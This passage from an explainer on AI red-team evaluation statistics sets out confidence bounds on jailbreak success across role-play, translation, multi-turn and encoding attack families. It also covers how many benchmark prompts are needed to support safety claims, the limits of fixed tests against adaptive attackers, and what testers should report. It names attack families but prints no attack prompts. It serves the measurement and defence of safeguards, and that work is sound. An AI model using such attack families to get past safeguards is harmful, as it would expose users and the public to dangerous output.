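The largest of the four ordinary bounds, 18.7%, is a valid 95% upper bound on the worst family's rate, with no correction for having tested four. Whichever family truly has the highest rate, its own bound covers that rate at least 95% of the time, and the largest bound is at least as high. To state a separate bound for each family and be 95% confident that all four are correct, a tester has to divide the 5% risk among them. The last column of the table gives the bounds calculated this way.

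The same method gives approximate 95% lower bounds on relative protection of 91% for role-play, 82% for translation, 73% for multi-turn and 56% for encoding. The tester can therefore claim that the safeguard stops at least 56% of the otherwise successful attacks in every family tested. Encoding sets this limit, but multi-turn sets the limit on residual success, so readers need to know which measure a claim refers to.

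The claim that safeguards protect equally across families of adversarial input becomes harder to support as the number of families grows. If each of four families has an 80% chance of passing, and the results are independent, all four pass only 41% of the time. A developer who includes more families should plan for more requests in each, because otherwise the safeguards are more likely to fail the more thorough test.

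### What no successes can show

Suppose the tester tries a fifth family on 200 requests and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 200 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes, or about 4,700 with one.

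Trying the same 200 requests 15 times each would also give 3,000 attempts, but a higher bound. If attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 375 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.8%. The tester can't estimate that correlation from a run with no successes, so they have to take it from another family or assume a high value. The bound also rises if the judge misses successes. With a miss rate of 23.6%, which the judge for the *AI Security Leaderboard* had, the bound after 200 attempts goes from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

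If the family never succeeds on the undefended comparator either, the bound is still correct, but it is no evidence that the safeguard works.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out which claims a safety evaluation can support at different harm rates. The paper compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate p, and under the other it does so half as often. A run of n prompts with no harmful answers favours the safer hypothesis, and it divides the odds of the unsafe one by

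[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate of harmful answers is 1%, a run with no harmful answers divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the same run divides the odds by only 1.3, because a model with that rate would still give no harmful answers in 59% of runs. The table gives the number of prompts that Kaur calculates are needed for each of three claims, assuming that the prompts are independent and that none gets a harmful answer.

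| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model this unsafe would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100 to justify release.

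Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but fall short by three orders of magnitude for rare ones. That shortfall depends on an assumed harm rate, since nobody has good measurements of how often models give the rarest kinds of harmful help. To detect a tenfold change in the odds, AdvBench would need about 90 times as many prompts at a harm rate of 0.01% and nearly 900 times as many at 0.001%. The general conclusion is more certain than the exact figure, because rarer harms require proportionally more prompts whatever the true rate is.

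An attack that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can provide as much evidence as many prompts. Suppose an expert's campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead break 85% of the safe models, even five failures in a row would provide less evidence than that. A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough for a good test. Kaur's figures are illustrations, and the share of safe models that an attack would break is hard to measure. The expert's whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses before it.

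### What more attempts cannot show

These bounds apply only to the attack families in the test. Attempts with four families, however many, put no limit on the success rate of a fifth. Even if the four were a random sample of all possible families and the safeguard held against every one of them, it could still be weak against up to 53% of all families, by the zero-success formula with n = 4. Lowering that figure to 5% would take a random sample of 59 families, with the safeguard holding against all of them.

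The attack families used in a test are not a random sample of possible attacks. Testers know about them because someone has already used or published them, and developers may have trained against them for the same reason. Kaur recommends reporting success rates for held-out families beside those for known ones. This gives a better idea of how well a safeguard works against unfamiliar attacks, although held-out families also include only attacks that someone has already invented.

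The bounds also assume that attackers don't adjust their prompts to the safeguard. Kaur says the most important open question bearing on the paper's results is the scaling of adaptive testing for rare harms.

Critics of tests with fixed categories can reasonably argue that the attacks a test omits matter most, since a determined attacker will look for them. A fixed test can also become less useful if developers train on its prompts or close copies of them, which can raise the score with little benefit against other attacks. Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues added attack families to AlphaSteer's training.

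Even so, a fixed test is very good at detecting when a safeguard gets worse. Suppose a developer releases a new version of the invented model, and multi-turn attacks now succeed on 44 of the same 200 requests, up from 28. If 20 requests are newly vulnerable and 4 are newly safe, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.0015. The prompts have not changed, so differences in topic or the attackers' skill can't explain the rise. The comparison would be less direct if an adaptive attacker took a different route against each version.

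The results by category also help the developer decide where to start repairs. With only an overall rate, the developer might add refusal training of every kind, whereas these results point to long conversations. A reproduced attack also shows that a weakness exists, however the tester sampled the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) an "existence proof".

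Fixed tests therefore provide strong evidence that a safeguard has got worse or has a particular flaw, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts under controlled access. A developer could then use a public set to find and repair weaknesses, and base claims about protection on prompts it has never seen.

### What to report

Missing details can make even a simple result impossible to check. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance or came with question-by-question results for the tasks concerned. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers collected five responses per prompt, but Anthropic did not publish how many were harmful, so a reader can't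 work out what share of the responses were harmful.

To check a claim about equal protection, a reader needs to see:

- the exact claim, the measure of protection it uses, and any margin or limit, with the reason for choosing it and the date when the tester fixed it
- the attack families, the rules for assigning attacks to them, and any categories that the tester added, merged or dropped after seeing results
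- the source of the base requests, how the tester checked that answering them would be harmful, and whether every family used the same ones
- the versions and settings of the safeguarded model and the undefended comparator, and the dates of the test
- the number of attempts per request, the effort allowed for each family, whether the attacks could adapt, and how several attempts became one verdict
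- the number of successes, refusals, misunderstandings and failed runs for each family on each model, as whole numbers
- the judge's error rates for each family, and the number of human labels behind them
- the statistical method, how it allowed for shared or repeated requests, and the number of comparisons the tester made
- an interval for every gap, and an upper bound for every family, including those with no successes
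- which families the developer trained against, if known, and the results for any held-out ones
- the result for each request, or the reason for withholding it
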